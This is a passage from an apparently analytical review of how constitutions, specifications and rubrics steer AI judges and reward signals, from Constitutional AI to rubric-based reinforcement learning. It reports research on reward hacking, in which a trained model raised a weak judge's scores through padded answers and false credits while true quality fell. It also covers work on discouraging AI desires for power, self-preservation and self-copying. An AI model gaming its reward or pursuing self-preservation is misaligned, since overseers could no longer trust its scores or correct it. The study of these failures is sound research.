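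In the second stage, the newly trained model writes two answers to a harmful request. The software again draws a principle at random and gives it to the separate feedback model, along with the two answers and a few solved examples. The feedback model's probabilities for the two answers, scaled to add up to 1, become the training labels for the preference model, whose scores guide reinforcement learning.

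Let p be the feedback model's probability for answer A, and r_A and r_B the preference model's scores for the two answers. Training the preference model minimises

−p log σ(r_A − r_B) − (1 − p) log σ(r_B − r_A)

which is lowest when r_A − r_B = log[p/(1 − p)]. A probability of 0.5 produces no gap, 0.6 a gap of 0.41 and 0.9 a gap of 2.20.

Each comparison uses one randomly drawn principle, so the feedback model never has to weigh principles against each other. Their effects are instead averaged across comparisons. Suppose the feedback model assigns a blunt refusal a probability of 0.9 under half the principles and 0.3 under the other half, which discourage accusatory answers. Over many similar comparisons the average is 0.6, so the preference model learns a mild preference for blunt refusals that no single principle would produce.

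Repeating a theme across several principles also gives it more weight. *C3AI* (2025) used a statistical method to reduce 58 of Anthropic's principles to 15 for training a model, and four of the 15 concern cultural sensitivity. If software picked one of the 15 at random for each comparison, cultural sensitivity would decide about 27 percent of the comparisons, whether or not anyone intended that.

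Bai and colleagues also tried letting the feedback model reason before it chose. Its reasoning usually led to a firm choice, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1, and the trained assistant's responses became more extreme. Limiting the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6 worked better. The limit doesn't change which response wins each pair, but it keeps the score gap to at most 0.41, compared with 4.60 for a probability of 0.99.

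### The number of principles and the human data

Bai and colleagues found that varying the number of principles used to rewrite answers didn't significantly change how harmless the answers were, as measured by a preference model trained on human ratings. For scoring, they judged informally that drawing from all sixteen principles gave more robust results than using one principle throughout.

Many of the sixteen principles describe harm in similar general terms, so removing some of them changes the content very little. The first result therefore doesn't show that the content hardly matters. It also fits a competing explanation, that any mention of harm activates a standard the model already has. A version with no principle, or with one about something else, would have helped separate these explanations.

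Models trained for too long became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to harmful requests. In a less formal experiment, Bai and colleagues changed the content of some principles to discourage overreaction and accusation, and the answers seemed to improve.

The principles also determined only part of the final score. The preference model learned from 182,831 harmlessness comparisons labelled by the feedback model and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons labelled by people, so people supplied about 43 percent of the labels. Human ratings had also shaped the original helpful assistant, and researchers wrote the solved examples. Although the method removed human labels for harmlessness, the balance between refusing and helping still depended heavily on human judgement.

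### One general principle or many specific ones

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) changed the content of the principles much more. They wanted to discourage an assistant from expressing five tendencies: desires to have power, preserve itself and copy itself, a taste for risk, and insistence on an identity of its own. The same feedback model compared the same pairs of answers under two sets of principles. One set had four principles for each tendency, and the other had nine versions of the idea that an AI should do what is best for humanity. The researchers then trained a 175-billion-parameter preference model on the labels from each set.

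Kundu and colleagues tested the preference models by having them score harmless and risky answers to about 1,000 questions on each of nine related traits. The general principles worked nearly as well as the specific ones on some traits and slightly worse on average. They did worst on self-identity, where the preference model scored the harmless answer higher only about 60 percent of the time. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait has only a tenuous connection to the good of humanity. If so, the specific principles supplied a requirement that the feedback model didn't infer from the general ones.

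On the other traits, the feedback model seems to have filled in much of what the general principles left out. But those principles were less general than the phrase "best for humanity" suggests. One favours answers in which an AI puts the good of humanity before its own interests, and an AI that did the reverse would come close to showing a desire for power or self-preservation.

The general principles produced a preference model that judged ordinary harm more accurately than the one produced by the specific principles. The test was 500 comparisons where four crowdworkers had agreed on the less harmful answer. Both models were trained on the same questions and answers, so apart from chance in training, the difference must come from the principles.

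The principles were effective on the nine traits only with the largest preference model. Preference models with 52 billion parameters or fewer did much worse, although they learned from the same labels. The feedback model had therefore applied the principles well enough to train the largest model, but the smaller ones couldn't learn the pattern in its choices.

Kundu and colleagues then used the preference models to train assistants. Crowdworkers found an assistant trained on the general principles and human helpfulness ratings about as helpful as one trained with ordinary Constitutional AI, and nearly as harmless. An assistant trained without the human ratings became steadily less helpful and, after about 250 training steps, somewhat evasive. The scores evidently didn't reward usefulness enough, even though "best for humanity" would seem to include it.

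Both assistants trained on the general principles also expressed much less desire for power or survival than the ordinary assistant. This is weaker evidence about the principles, because their preference models had learned from questions about AI tendencies, while the ordinary assistant's had learned from requests meant to provoke harmful answers. As a side effect of the training, these assistants answered no to almost every question about whether they would make statements such as "I believe we should welcome immigrants into our country", apparently because they had learned to express no preference at all.

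### A public constitution and a company's

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) compared two complete constitutions, one based on public input and one written by Anthropic. For the public one, they asked 1,002 US adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then sorted the voters into two groups by their opinions. They scored each statement by multiplying the share of the first group likely to agree with it by the share of the second. A statement with 90 percent support in one group and 80 percent in the other would score 0.72, just below the cutoff of 0.723. The researchers merged similar statements so that repetition wouldn't give an idea extra weight, whereas Anthropic's constitution uses the word "harmless" six times.

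Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and one on Anthropic's. Everything else was the same, including the requests, the human helpfulness ratings and the random seed.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, % correct | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| School mathematics, % correct | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Helpfulness, Elo rating | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
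| Harmlessness, Elo rating | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

A lead of 22 Elo points means an expected win rate of about 53 percent, and Huang and colleagues describe this lead as only just statistically significant. Its direction is slightly uncertain because they label the row "Harmfulness" in their table but treat it as harmlessness in the text. The equal scores for knowledge and mathematics are unsurprising, since neither constitution is about those subjects.

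The clearest difference was in social bias. The model with the public constitution showed less bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, with a comparatively large reduction for disability. That larger reduction is consistent with the public constitution's principle about being accessible to people with disabilities, a focus Anthropic's constitution lacks. But there was only one model per constitution, so the nine results come from the same pair of models and are not independent evidence.

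On political opinions, neither model leaned further towards one side than the other. The answers of the model with the public constitution were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, probably because it declined to answer more often. But it did answer some contentious factual questions that the other model refused. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, for example, it explained the evidence that the landing was real. The researchers wrote these prompts to bring out differences between the constitutions, so the examples don't show how common such differences are.

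These null results are weak evidence that changing a constitution has little effect. About half the concepts in the two texts overlapped. The training requests were also chosen to provoke harmful answers, so a principle about accessibility had few chances to affect the outcome of a comparison. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that requests suited to the public constitution might have worked better. They also had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles.

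*MedConstBench* (2026) measured how four constitutions changed ten models' answers on medical ethics from a baseline, scoring the answers for autonomy, justice, beneficence (doing good) and non-maleficence (avoiding harm). Beneficence scores were close to the maximum at baseline and barely changed under any constitution, while autonomy and justice scores started lower and changed most. The models may already have applied the constitutions' standard for beneficence, or the scale may have left no room for improvement. The benchmark scores the models' own answers, so it can't show how the same constitutions would change the models' verdicts as judges.

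### Three judges and one specification

OpenAI's Model Spec, a long document on how the company's models should behave, is much more detailed than a list of short principles. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three judges the full text and had them decide whether 5,000 responses from OpenAI models complied with it.

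Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 percent of the responses as non-compliant or ambiguous, compared with 36.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 35.5 percent for OpenAI's o3. Claude and o3 agreed least often, 67.5 percent of the time, and o3 and Gemini agreed most often, 76.8 percent of the time. Judges with the same flag rates would agree slightly more than half the time by chance. Agreement among all three was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

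Claude and o3 disagreed on 32.5 percent of responses, although Claude's flag rate was only 12.6 percentage points higher. It follows that Claude alone flagged about 22.5 percent of responses and o3 alone flagged about 10 percent. If Claude had flagged everything o3 did and more, they would have disagreed on only 12.6 percent, so correcting for overall severity would leave most of the disagreement in place.

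In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change but still prepared the children for college. The response gave a detailed outline that omitted both topics. o3 judged the response compliant with the specification because it contained no scientific falsehoods. Claude judged it non-compliant because the specification emphasises factual accuracy and well-supported science, and the response deliberately omitted established theories.

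These readings could produce opposite preference pairs. A second answer might have the same outline plus a short unit on evolution and a note that college biology courses will assume knowledge of it. If accuracy means stating nothing false, both answers are accurate and the first wins because it does what the parent asked, but if accuracy means giving a reliable picture of science, the second wins. Adding a sentence about omissions to the specification could settle the case, but its writers would have to decide which reading they wanted.

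Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to differences in interpretation rather than oversights. But the scenarios force a choice between two values, so judges would probably agree more often on ordinary requests. Without repeated verdicts from the same judge, it's also unclear how much of the disagreement is random.

A specification can also fail to separate better answers from worse ones when the judges agree. In another scenario, OpenAI's models all refused to explain how to make a firearm from household items. Some suggested other ways to stay safe and others only refused, but all the responses passed. If developers used those verdicts as scores, the answers would tie and produce no preference pair, even though most people would prefer the more helpful refusals.

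Judges may agree much better on which models comply most than on how often each model breaks the rules. *BMMS* (2026) measured how often models broke the firm rules in their own developers' specifications. Its three judges found that GPT-4o broke them in 9, 14 and 17 of 40 tests (22.5, 35.0 and 42.5 percent). On the study's wider compliance measure, two of the judges ranked the models identically, and the third swapped only two models with nearly equal scores. This doesn't guarantee stable preference pairs, because several answers from one model are probably much harder to rank than different models are.

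### Separating interpretation from noise

In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) had models write principles to explain people's choices between pairs of answers. Six models then decided which answer each principle favoured. When two models both thought a principle applied, they chose the same answer about 72 percent of the time, while a single model matched its own earlier choice 80.5 percent of the time.

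Clifford and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement reflects different interpretations. In their results, using different models adds about 8 percentage points of disagreement to the 19.5 points that occur when one model repeats the task. Many of these principles were vague or narrow, which could increase both figures.

Clifford and colleagues also tested whether the way the principles are combined affects the result. In one method, they gave a model the whole list and asked for an overall choice. In the other, they took a majority vote of the verdicts on each principle. The two methods chose the same answer in only 73.4 percent of comparisons. The model's overall choice matched people's choices 64.5 percent of the time, and the majority vote matched them 60.7 percent of the time. The researchers suggest that the model filled gaps in the list with its own preferences.

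Overfitting probably also explains part of that difference. The researchers had picked principles that worked well under majority voting on the training data, where the vote scored 69.5 percent and the model 66.4, and the vote's score dropped more on new data. When they discarded weak principles early and rewrote others using examples of their failures, agreement between the methods rose to 78.4 percent and their accuracy was almost equal, apparently because the better principles left less to the model's own judgment.

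Writing a principle as code removes the need for interpretation, but this works only for some requirements. *CAPE* (2025) reports 67 percent agreement between models on critiques in the style of Constitutional AI and 99.7 percent on executable rules. The rules cover properties that software can check directly, so the comparison doesn't show that code could replace a principle about kindness or harm.

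### What happens when someone clarifies a principle

He et al. found widespread disagreement among five models about rules adapted from Claude's earlier constitution. The constitution's original principles tell a judge to choose the response that does more of something, whereas the adapted rules state what every response must do. A judge can easily choose the more supportive of two answers about cooking, but may struggle to say whether a recipe "must support and encourage" liberty. The high rates of disagreement may therefore overstate the problem for pairwise scoring.

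The models also differed in how they interpreted rules. He and colleagues looked at cases where a narrow reading of a rule's words and a broad reading of its purpose gave opposite verdicts. Without instructions, all five models leaned towards the broad reading on average, though to different degrees. For a rule about avoiding toxicity, racism and other harms, most leaned towards the narrow reading. The same constitution could therefore produce different training labels with a different judge.

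In a further experiment, the researchers revised five rules to reduce disagreement. One model judged each response under twelve ways of interpreting a rule, such as the narrow and broad readings. They measured disagreement as entropy:

D = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

where P(y) is the share of interpretations that lead to verdict y. If all twelve agree, D is 0. If one differs from the other eleven, D is 0.41, and an even split gives 1. For the rule that a response must "minimize overall threats to humanity", average entropy was 0.413. After a revision that told the model to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", it fell to 0.033.

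The other four rules improved as well, and most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning. But agreement can rise because a rule has become easier to satisfy. The original rule on torture and slavery requires a response to discourage and oppose them, which is hard to apply to a response about an unrelated topic such as spreadsheets. The revised rule only forbids promoting or condoning them, so almost any ordinary response passes. Two other revisions also replace a requirement with a prohibition. Such rules are good for catching violations, but they give a judge little basis for choosing between two acceptable answers.

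### Anthropic's 2026 constitution

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution is very different from the sixteen short principles of 2022. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, says it is more than 35,000 tokens long (tokens are the word-sized pieces of text that models read). Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that it moves from rigid rules to reasoning from principles, though the constitution keeps some absolute limits, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons.

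It also ranks safety first, then ethics, then the company's guidelines, then helpfulness. This gives a judge some guidance on conflicts, which the random draw of 2022 didn't. If one answer is more helpful and another is safer, the safer one should generally win. The judge still has to decide whether the difference in safety is real and large enough to matter, so the ranking alone doesn't settle every conflict.

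The constitution is a judging text in the sense used here because Claude uses it to rank possible responses. According to Anthropic, Claude also uses it to write material that helps later models learn and understand the constitution, conversations where the constitution might be relevant, and responses that fit its values. A model can learn from all of this without anyone scoring an answer.

Using the constitution to judge answers can change which of two answers wins, whereas training on it changes the model directly. The model learns to predict the text itself or other writing based on it. There is public evidence that a model has learned an earlier version this way. Willison recounts how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values that wasn't in its prompt, and Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that Claude was trained on the document. But being able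 to recite the document doesn't show that the model uses it when ranking answers.

Training a model on the constitution also makes the constitution's influence as a judging text harder to measure, because the weights θ already partly encode the text t. Suppose such a model ranks answers the same way with and without the constitution in the prompt. For most judges, this would suggest that the standard came from the model rather than the designers. Here it could also mean that the model learned the designers' standard during training.

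Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that its content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". It could do so through training or through the prompt. To distinguish the two, researchers could train one copy of a model on the constitution and another without it, then have both rank the same answers with and without the text in the prompt. If the prompt changed only the second copy's rankings, the first had probably learned the standard during training.

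The constitution credits "several Claude models" among its authors, so the designers' authorship is not entirely separate from the model. Asgari and colleagues found that models revising a rubric kept adding requirements. Something similar could have happened here, although people may have chosen or rewritten what the models contributed. Comparing successive drafts would show which requirements began with a model and which the human authors kept.

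## Models trained on rubric scores

Most of the experiments so far examine only the judge's verdicts. Even if a judge follows a rubric closely, the model in training may not learn the rubric's standard, because it usually gets only scores and sees neither the rubric nor the judge's reasons. For example, if long answers happen to satisfy more criteria, the model may learn to write long answers.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) at the data company Scale AI studied this kind of training in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They wanted to use reinforcement learning on medical and scientific questions whose answers software can't check. Writing criteria by hand for 40,000 questions would have been expensive, so they wrote instructions for a model to generate them.

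### From an instruction to a reward

GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the scientific ones, each following an instruction for its field. Each model had to read a question and a reference answer, write 7 to 20 criteria, and label each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The rubrics average 7.5 criteria, so the models mostly stayed near the minimum.

During training, Qwen2.5-7B writes 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini judges them. With explicit weighting, the judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and software calculates the reward, the score used in reinforcement learning:

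r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls.

One of their science questions is whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene. The table shows a paraphrase of the question's rubric, applied to two invented answers. The first answer is that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol, because both are polar and benzene isn't. The second is long and covers everything the rubric lists, but concludes that benzene is the better solvent.

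| Criterion | Category | Weight | Short, correct answer | Long, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says boric acid is more soluble in ethanol | Essential | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| Contrasts polar ethanol with non-polar benzene | Essential | 1.0 | Met | Met |
| Discusses solubility constants | Important | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Explains the effect of "immulcifiers" | Important | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
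| Analyses the properties of the acid and solvents | Important | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Doesn't treat boric acid as an ionic compound | Pitfall | 0.9 | Met | Met |
| Adds examples or further detail | Optional | 0.3 | Not met | Met |
| **Reward** | | | 2.9 / 5.3 = 0.55 | 4.3 / 5.3 = 0.81 |

The wrong answer wins easily. It would still get 0.68 if a strict judge also refused it credit for analysing the properties because the analysis supports a false conclusion. The instruction defines an essential criterion as one whose omission invalidates the response, but the weighted sum doesn't implement that definition, since an answer can make up for missing an essential criterion by meeting a few less important ones.

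With implicit weighting, the judge reads the whole rubric, including the category labels, and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. It could give the wrong answer a 2 because the main conclusion is false, which is closer to the instruction on essential criteria, or an 8 because the answer is detailed. The prompt only tells the judge to consider the criteria "holistically", so the designers have left it to the judge to decide how much each criterion counts.

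Gunjal and colleagues say they phrase pitfalls positively, as in "avoids misinformation", so that meeting one earns credit. But their instructions give examples that begin with "Does not mention", and the medical instructions require every pitfall to begin with either that phrase or "Recommends". If the judge reads such a criterion literally, an answer with the fault meets it, and the formula rewards the fault. The boric acid pitfall is worded so that avoiding the fault earns credit, but a published medical one is worded the other way. Pitfalls carry about 16 percent of the total weight in the medical set, so this could matter unless the researchers reworded them before training or the judge interpreted them as intended.

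### Which parts of the method changed the trained model

Both kinds of weighting produced better models than training on a rating from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Implicit weighting did best, with relative gains of up to 31 percent on HealthBench and 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. The GPQA-Diamond gain is especially useful evidence because a model can't raise its score on a multiple-choice test by pleasing a judge.

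Gunjal and colleagues also trained a model using the same four criteria for every question: the answer should be correct, complete, concise and helpful. This model did worse than the one trained with question-specific rubrics. They attribute the gap to generic criteria missing what each question requires, which is probably part of the explanation. The specific rubrics also contained facts from the reference answers, which helped the judge recognise a correct answer.

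A smaller experiment helps to separate the two. Gunjal and colleagues trained models on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested them on 1,000 others.

| What the judge received in training | HealthBench score, % |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9 |
| Reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8 |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9 |

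A rubric written without a reference answer added about 8 points, although it contained no facts that the rubric writer didn't already know. A reference answer alone added about as much. Using the reference answer to write the rubric added another 4 points, so the facts and the division into criteria both seem to help.

Training on model-written rubrics based on reference answers worked about as well as training on rubrics written by people, even though HealthBench uses physician-written rubrics, which should favour a model trained on human-written ones. The difference of 1.1 points is too small to show that the model wrote better rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues report 35.9 percent in one comparison and 37.2 percent in another for what looks like the same recipe, so differences of about a point may be due to chance in training.

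That also limits what the comparison of weighting schemes can show. The score was 37.2 percent with the full rubric, 37.2 without the pitfall criteria, 38.8 without category labels and 34.9 with only the essential criteria. Dropping the less important criteria probably did some harm. Removing the labels did not lower the score, which suggests that the judge either ignored them or would have applied similar priorities without them. Gunjal and colleagues think the pitfall criteria added nothing because it is hard for a model to predict which mistakes another model will make. The inconsistent wording of those criteria may also have contributed.

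The choice of rubric writer had a modest effect. Without reference answers, the model scored 34.2 percent when trained with GPT-4o's rubrics and between 31.1 and 32.7 percent with those of five other writers. Even with rubrics by Qwen-7B, which is the same size as the trained model, it scored 31.9 percent.

Changing the judge had an effect of similar size. In another test, four judges each trained one model with rubrics and one without.

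| Judge | With rubrics, % | Without rubrics, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9 | 25.3 |
| Qwen-32B | 26.2 | 25.4 |
| Qwen-14B | 25.0 | 24.9 |
| Qwen-7B | 26.7 | 22.0 |

Gunjal and colleagues conclude that rubrics help small judges approach the quality of large ones. Qwen-7B's result supports this, but with rubrics it also outperformed judges two and four times its size, which again suggests some noise. The range across judges shrank only from 3.4 to 2.9 points.

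A test of the judges alone, on about 3,000 pairs of answers, gives firmer evidence. Clinicians had approved one answer in each pair, and the other was a version of it that a model had rewritten to be worse. Rubrics made judges of every size more accurate, especially the small ones. The rubric writer probably worked from the same approved answers. If so, the rubrics listed many of the facts that the worse versions had lost, which would make this test easier than ordinary judging.

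### When the designers write only the instruction

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, the designers' words determine a rubric's form, its four categories and the kinds of quality it may cover, but the judge never receives those words as criteria. The rest of the rubric comes from the question, the reference answer and the rubric writer.

In the boric acid rubric, only the first criterion follows from the reference answer, a single sentence saying that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol than in benzene. The criteria about solubility constants and "immulcifiers" come from the question, and the others come at least partly from the model's knowledge of chemistry. The question's author probably meant "emulsifiers", and o3-mini copied the mistake into a criterion worth 0.7. An answer that pointed out the error without explaining what the term meant might lose those points.

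Later projects use the instruction given to the rubric writer to control where the criteria come from. *MetaRubric* (2026) tells the writer to treat the source material as the authority on facts, add no unsupported facts, and cite the facts behind each criterion. The writer also may not use candidate answers to define the requirements. *QUBRIC* (2026) instead has its rubric writer compare an answer from a stronger model with one from the model in training. Anything the stronger model did well that the other didn't becomes a critical requirement.

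Most of the standard should come from the source under the first instruction, but under the second, much of it comes from the stronger model, including any habits that the rubric writer mistakes for quality. For example, if the stronger model tends to end with a summary and the weaker one doesn't, the rubric could require a summary even though no designer asked for one.

For training, the template in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) also requires criteria that distinguish between answers even when all are acceptable, and that don't let an answer score well through keywords, length or superficial coverage. The first requirement is sensible because the model learns nothing from tied answers, but it also pushes the rubric writer to find differences the designers may not care about.

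*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes furthest in giving the model control over the standard used to score it. The model in training also researches and writes the rubrics for its own training, as in SIGMA, so what it includes in a rubric may change as it learns. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes this as the latest stage in the development of rubrics, which began as evaluation tools, became training signals and are now becoming standards that models generate for themselves.

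### Written rubrics and self-critique in Kimi K2

Moonshot AI had Kimi K2 use written rubrics on a much larger scale to compare its own answers on tasks such as creative writing and open-ended questions. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) calls the model a critic in this role.

The critic applies three core rubrics, which Moonshot describes as the assistant's fundamental values. The first favours succinct answers that fully address what the user wants, the second favours natural, engaging conversation, and the third favours a neutral tone without flattery or comments on the question. There are also two prescriptive rubrics. One forbids opening with a compliment to the user or the question, and the other forbids explaining why the answer is good. The second rule makes sense for a model that judges itself, because the critic might otherwise give an answer a higher score for claiming to be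 good. Moonshot's staff also wrote rubrics for particular kinds of request.

None of the three core rubrics directly requires an answer to be true, although Moonshot lists factuality among the goals of this training. That requirement has to come from the staff's rubrics or from the critic itself. Moonshot also keeps training the critic on tasks whose answers software can check, hoping this will improve its judgement on other tasks. It wants the critic's standards to change along with the model, whereas any such change in the original self-rewarding loop was a by-product.

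The report says that, as a likely side effect, the rubrics may favour answers that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous or subjective. It attributes this to the core rubric on clarity, which calls for a single, well-defined answer when the user expects a choice, and to the prescriptive rules, which penalise disclaimers such as "I might be wrong". As a result, the model may overstate its certainty.

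Only the first reason follows directly from the published text, because neither of the two published rules mentions disclaimers or hedging. Either Moonshot's full rules contain more than the published versions, or the critic extended the ban on self-praise to any comment an answer makes about itself. If the full rules contain more, Moonshot could delete a line, but if the critic extended the ban, Moonshot would have to add an exception for honest doubt and check that the critic applied it.

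Moonshot didn't publish a comparison with a model trained without the rubrics, so the report can't establish how much they changed Kimi K2. Succinct answers, for instance, could also come from a separate training rule that cuts off and penalises answers above a length limit. The critic may also weigh the rubrics against its own priorities, so even a complete record of its input wouldn't show how it reached its rankings.

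DeepSeek, another Chinese company, uses a more indirect method. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it first trains a separate specialist model for each area, such as mathematics, coding or following instructions, using reward models tailored to specific success criteria. A single model then learns to imitate all the specialists. *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), a technical commentary, says that on tasks where software can't check the answer, the model being trained also acts as the judge and learns both roles together. Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, notes that this reduces the need for human labels but still requires evaluation data guided by rubrics.

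If a judge learns a rubric's standard from such data, the standard becomes part of its weights, so editing the rubric won't change the scores until the judge is retrained. The rubric affects the final model even less directly, because that model learns from the specialists' word choices and can learn a requirement only if a specialist has already learned to meet it.

### Separating judge errors from gaps in the rubric

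Reward hacking means raising the score without improving what it is supposed to measure. This can happen in two ways during training on rubric scores. The judge may credit criteria that the answer doesn't meet, or the answer may meet every criterion and still be bad because the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to distinguish the two in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

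Researchers trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical or scientific questions, with a rubric for each question. The runs in each field differed only in the judge, which was either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 later applied the same rubrics to the same answers. On answers the model gave before this training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of scientific ones. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92 percent in both fields.

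The panel uses the same text and formula as the training judge, so any gap between their scores must come from the judges. With GPT-4o-mini, the training score rose sharply, while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. With GPT-OSS-120B, the two scores stayed close.

Mahmoud and colleagues also calculated how often all three panel members rejected a criterion that the training judge had started to credit since the previous check. With GPT-4o-mini, this rate rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on scientific ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, it didn't rise, staying between 15 and 28 percent.

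A rising share of false credits doesn't necessarily mean that the model is learning to fool the judge. Suppose the judge wrongly credits 20 new criteria between any two checks. If the model actually meets 30 new criteria at first and only 10 later, the share of false credits rises from 40 to 67 percent, even though mistakes are no more frequent. The widening gap between the two total scores is better evidence, because it shows that false credits were accumulating. Scores on HealthBench, an outside test, also support this. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the model's score rose from 21.4 to 29.3 percent and then slipped to 27.7, while with GPT-OSS-120B it ended at 31.6. So even with the weak judge, training improved the model before the gains began to reverse.

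The judge wrongly gave credit in three ways, about equally often. It accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, treated implied points as stated, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions.

Some of these mistakes also depend on the rubric. If one criterion requires both a diagnosis and the reason for it, the judge may give credit even when the reason is missing. Two separate criteria would prevent this. The prompt already told the judge to give credit only if every part was met, so the weak judge failed to follow a clear instruction. But designers who know this can write criteria that make the error less likely.

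### Answers that satisfied the rubric and got worse

To find gaps in the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained model's answers with those of the medical model trained with the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent when it rated the answers without them. The table shows the panel's average ratings without the rubrics, on a seven-point scale.

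| | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers had grown from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the rubrics reward. About 90 percent of the weight went to criteria that require an answer to contain something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Less than 9 percent went to criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the model went from satisfying 27.6 percent of the first kind to 42.5 percent, but fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent on the second.

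Before training, for example, the model satisfied 25.6 percent of the criteria that require safety disclaimers, and afterwards it satisfied 60.4 percent. The disclaimers were presumably meant to make its answers safer, but the panel rated the answers slightly less safe after training.

Mahmoud and colleagues call the second set of ratings rubric-free, but the panel still received judging instructions that defined the five qualities in the table and said that an answer listing many items with several errors should score below a shorter, accurate one. The same three models therefore reversed their preference between the same answers when given different instructions. This is strong evidence that the designers' instructions determine a capable judge's verdicts, but weaker evidence that the judges' own standard favoured the untrained model, because the second set explicitly called for penalising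 padding and false claims. Asking for a simple preference, without listing any qualities, would be a better test of the judges' own standard.

The link between the rubrics' emphasis and the longer answers is also only a correlation. Among answers to the same question, those that met more of the content criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), while criteria about avoiding things had no such relationship with length. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a model on rubrics with more weight on errors and padding, which would be the natural way to test whether the emphasis causes the longer answers.

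HealthBench scores would not have shown most of this decline. Its physician-written rubrics also give about three-quarters of their weight to what an answer contains, and the trained model's score on them rose substantially. But when the panel rated answers to the same questions on the five qualities, overall quality fell 0.24 points. *Rubrics as Rewards* measured its gains partly on HealthBench, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge in both training and testing, so some of those gains could be false in either of the two ways.

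### How much of the false gain each cause explains

The comparison between the two training judges comes closest to a split. The table shows how much the overall quality rating changed during training.

| | Trained with GPT-4o-mini | Trained with GPT-OSS-120B | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | −2.26 | −0.95 | 58% |
| Scientific questions | −1.65 | −0.31 | 81% |

(The medical figure for GPT-OSS-120B differs slightly from the fall of 1.02 in the panel's ratings, apparently because only GPT-5.4 rated the answers here.)

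Better judging avoided more than half of the loss on medical questions and about four-fifths on scientific ones. Some of the remaining loss may be due to the stronger judge's own mistakes rather than the rubrics. The effects of judging and rubrics also interact. Medical answers grew about fourfold when the model was trained with GPT-4o-mini, compared with nearly threefold with the stronger judge, and a criterion that penalised padding might have prevented much of the loss under either judge. Had the rubrics been improved first, they could then have appeared to explain most of the problem. Each combination of field and judge also had only one training run.

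The comparison still suggests that developers can usefully improve the judge first and then the rubric. Even a good rubric is of little use with a poor judge, and replacing GPT-4o-mini as the judge helped in both fields. Once the judge agrees with the panel on more than nine criteria in ten, a better judge still can't apply penalties that the rubric doesn't contain.

### How much of a rubric the model takes in

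Mahmoud and colleagues also measured whether the model behaves as if it had read the rubric. They have it write answers with the rubric t in its prompt, then compare how likely it finds those answers with and without the rubric:

Δ = average of [log π(a | q) − log π(a | q, t)]

Δ is averaged per piece of text. It is normally negative, because an answer written with the rubric in view is less likely without it, and it approaches zero as the model learns to write that way without seeing the rubric. Within each run, the correlation between Δ and the panel's scores was between 0.91 and 0.97. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, Δ stopped improving partway through training, although the judge's scores kept rising.

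On medical questions, putting the rubric in the untrained model's prompt raised the score the panel gave it from 0.25 to 0.75. In the training run with GPT-4o-mini, the model's best score without the rubric in its prompt was 0.38, a gain about a quarter as large.

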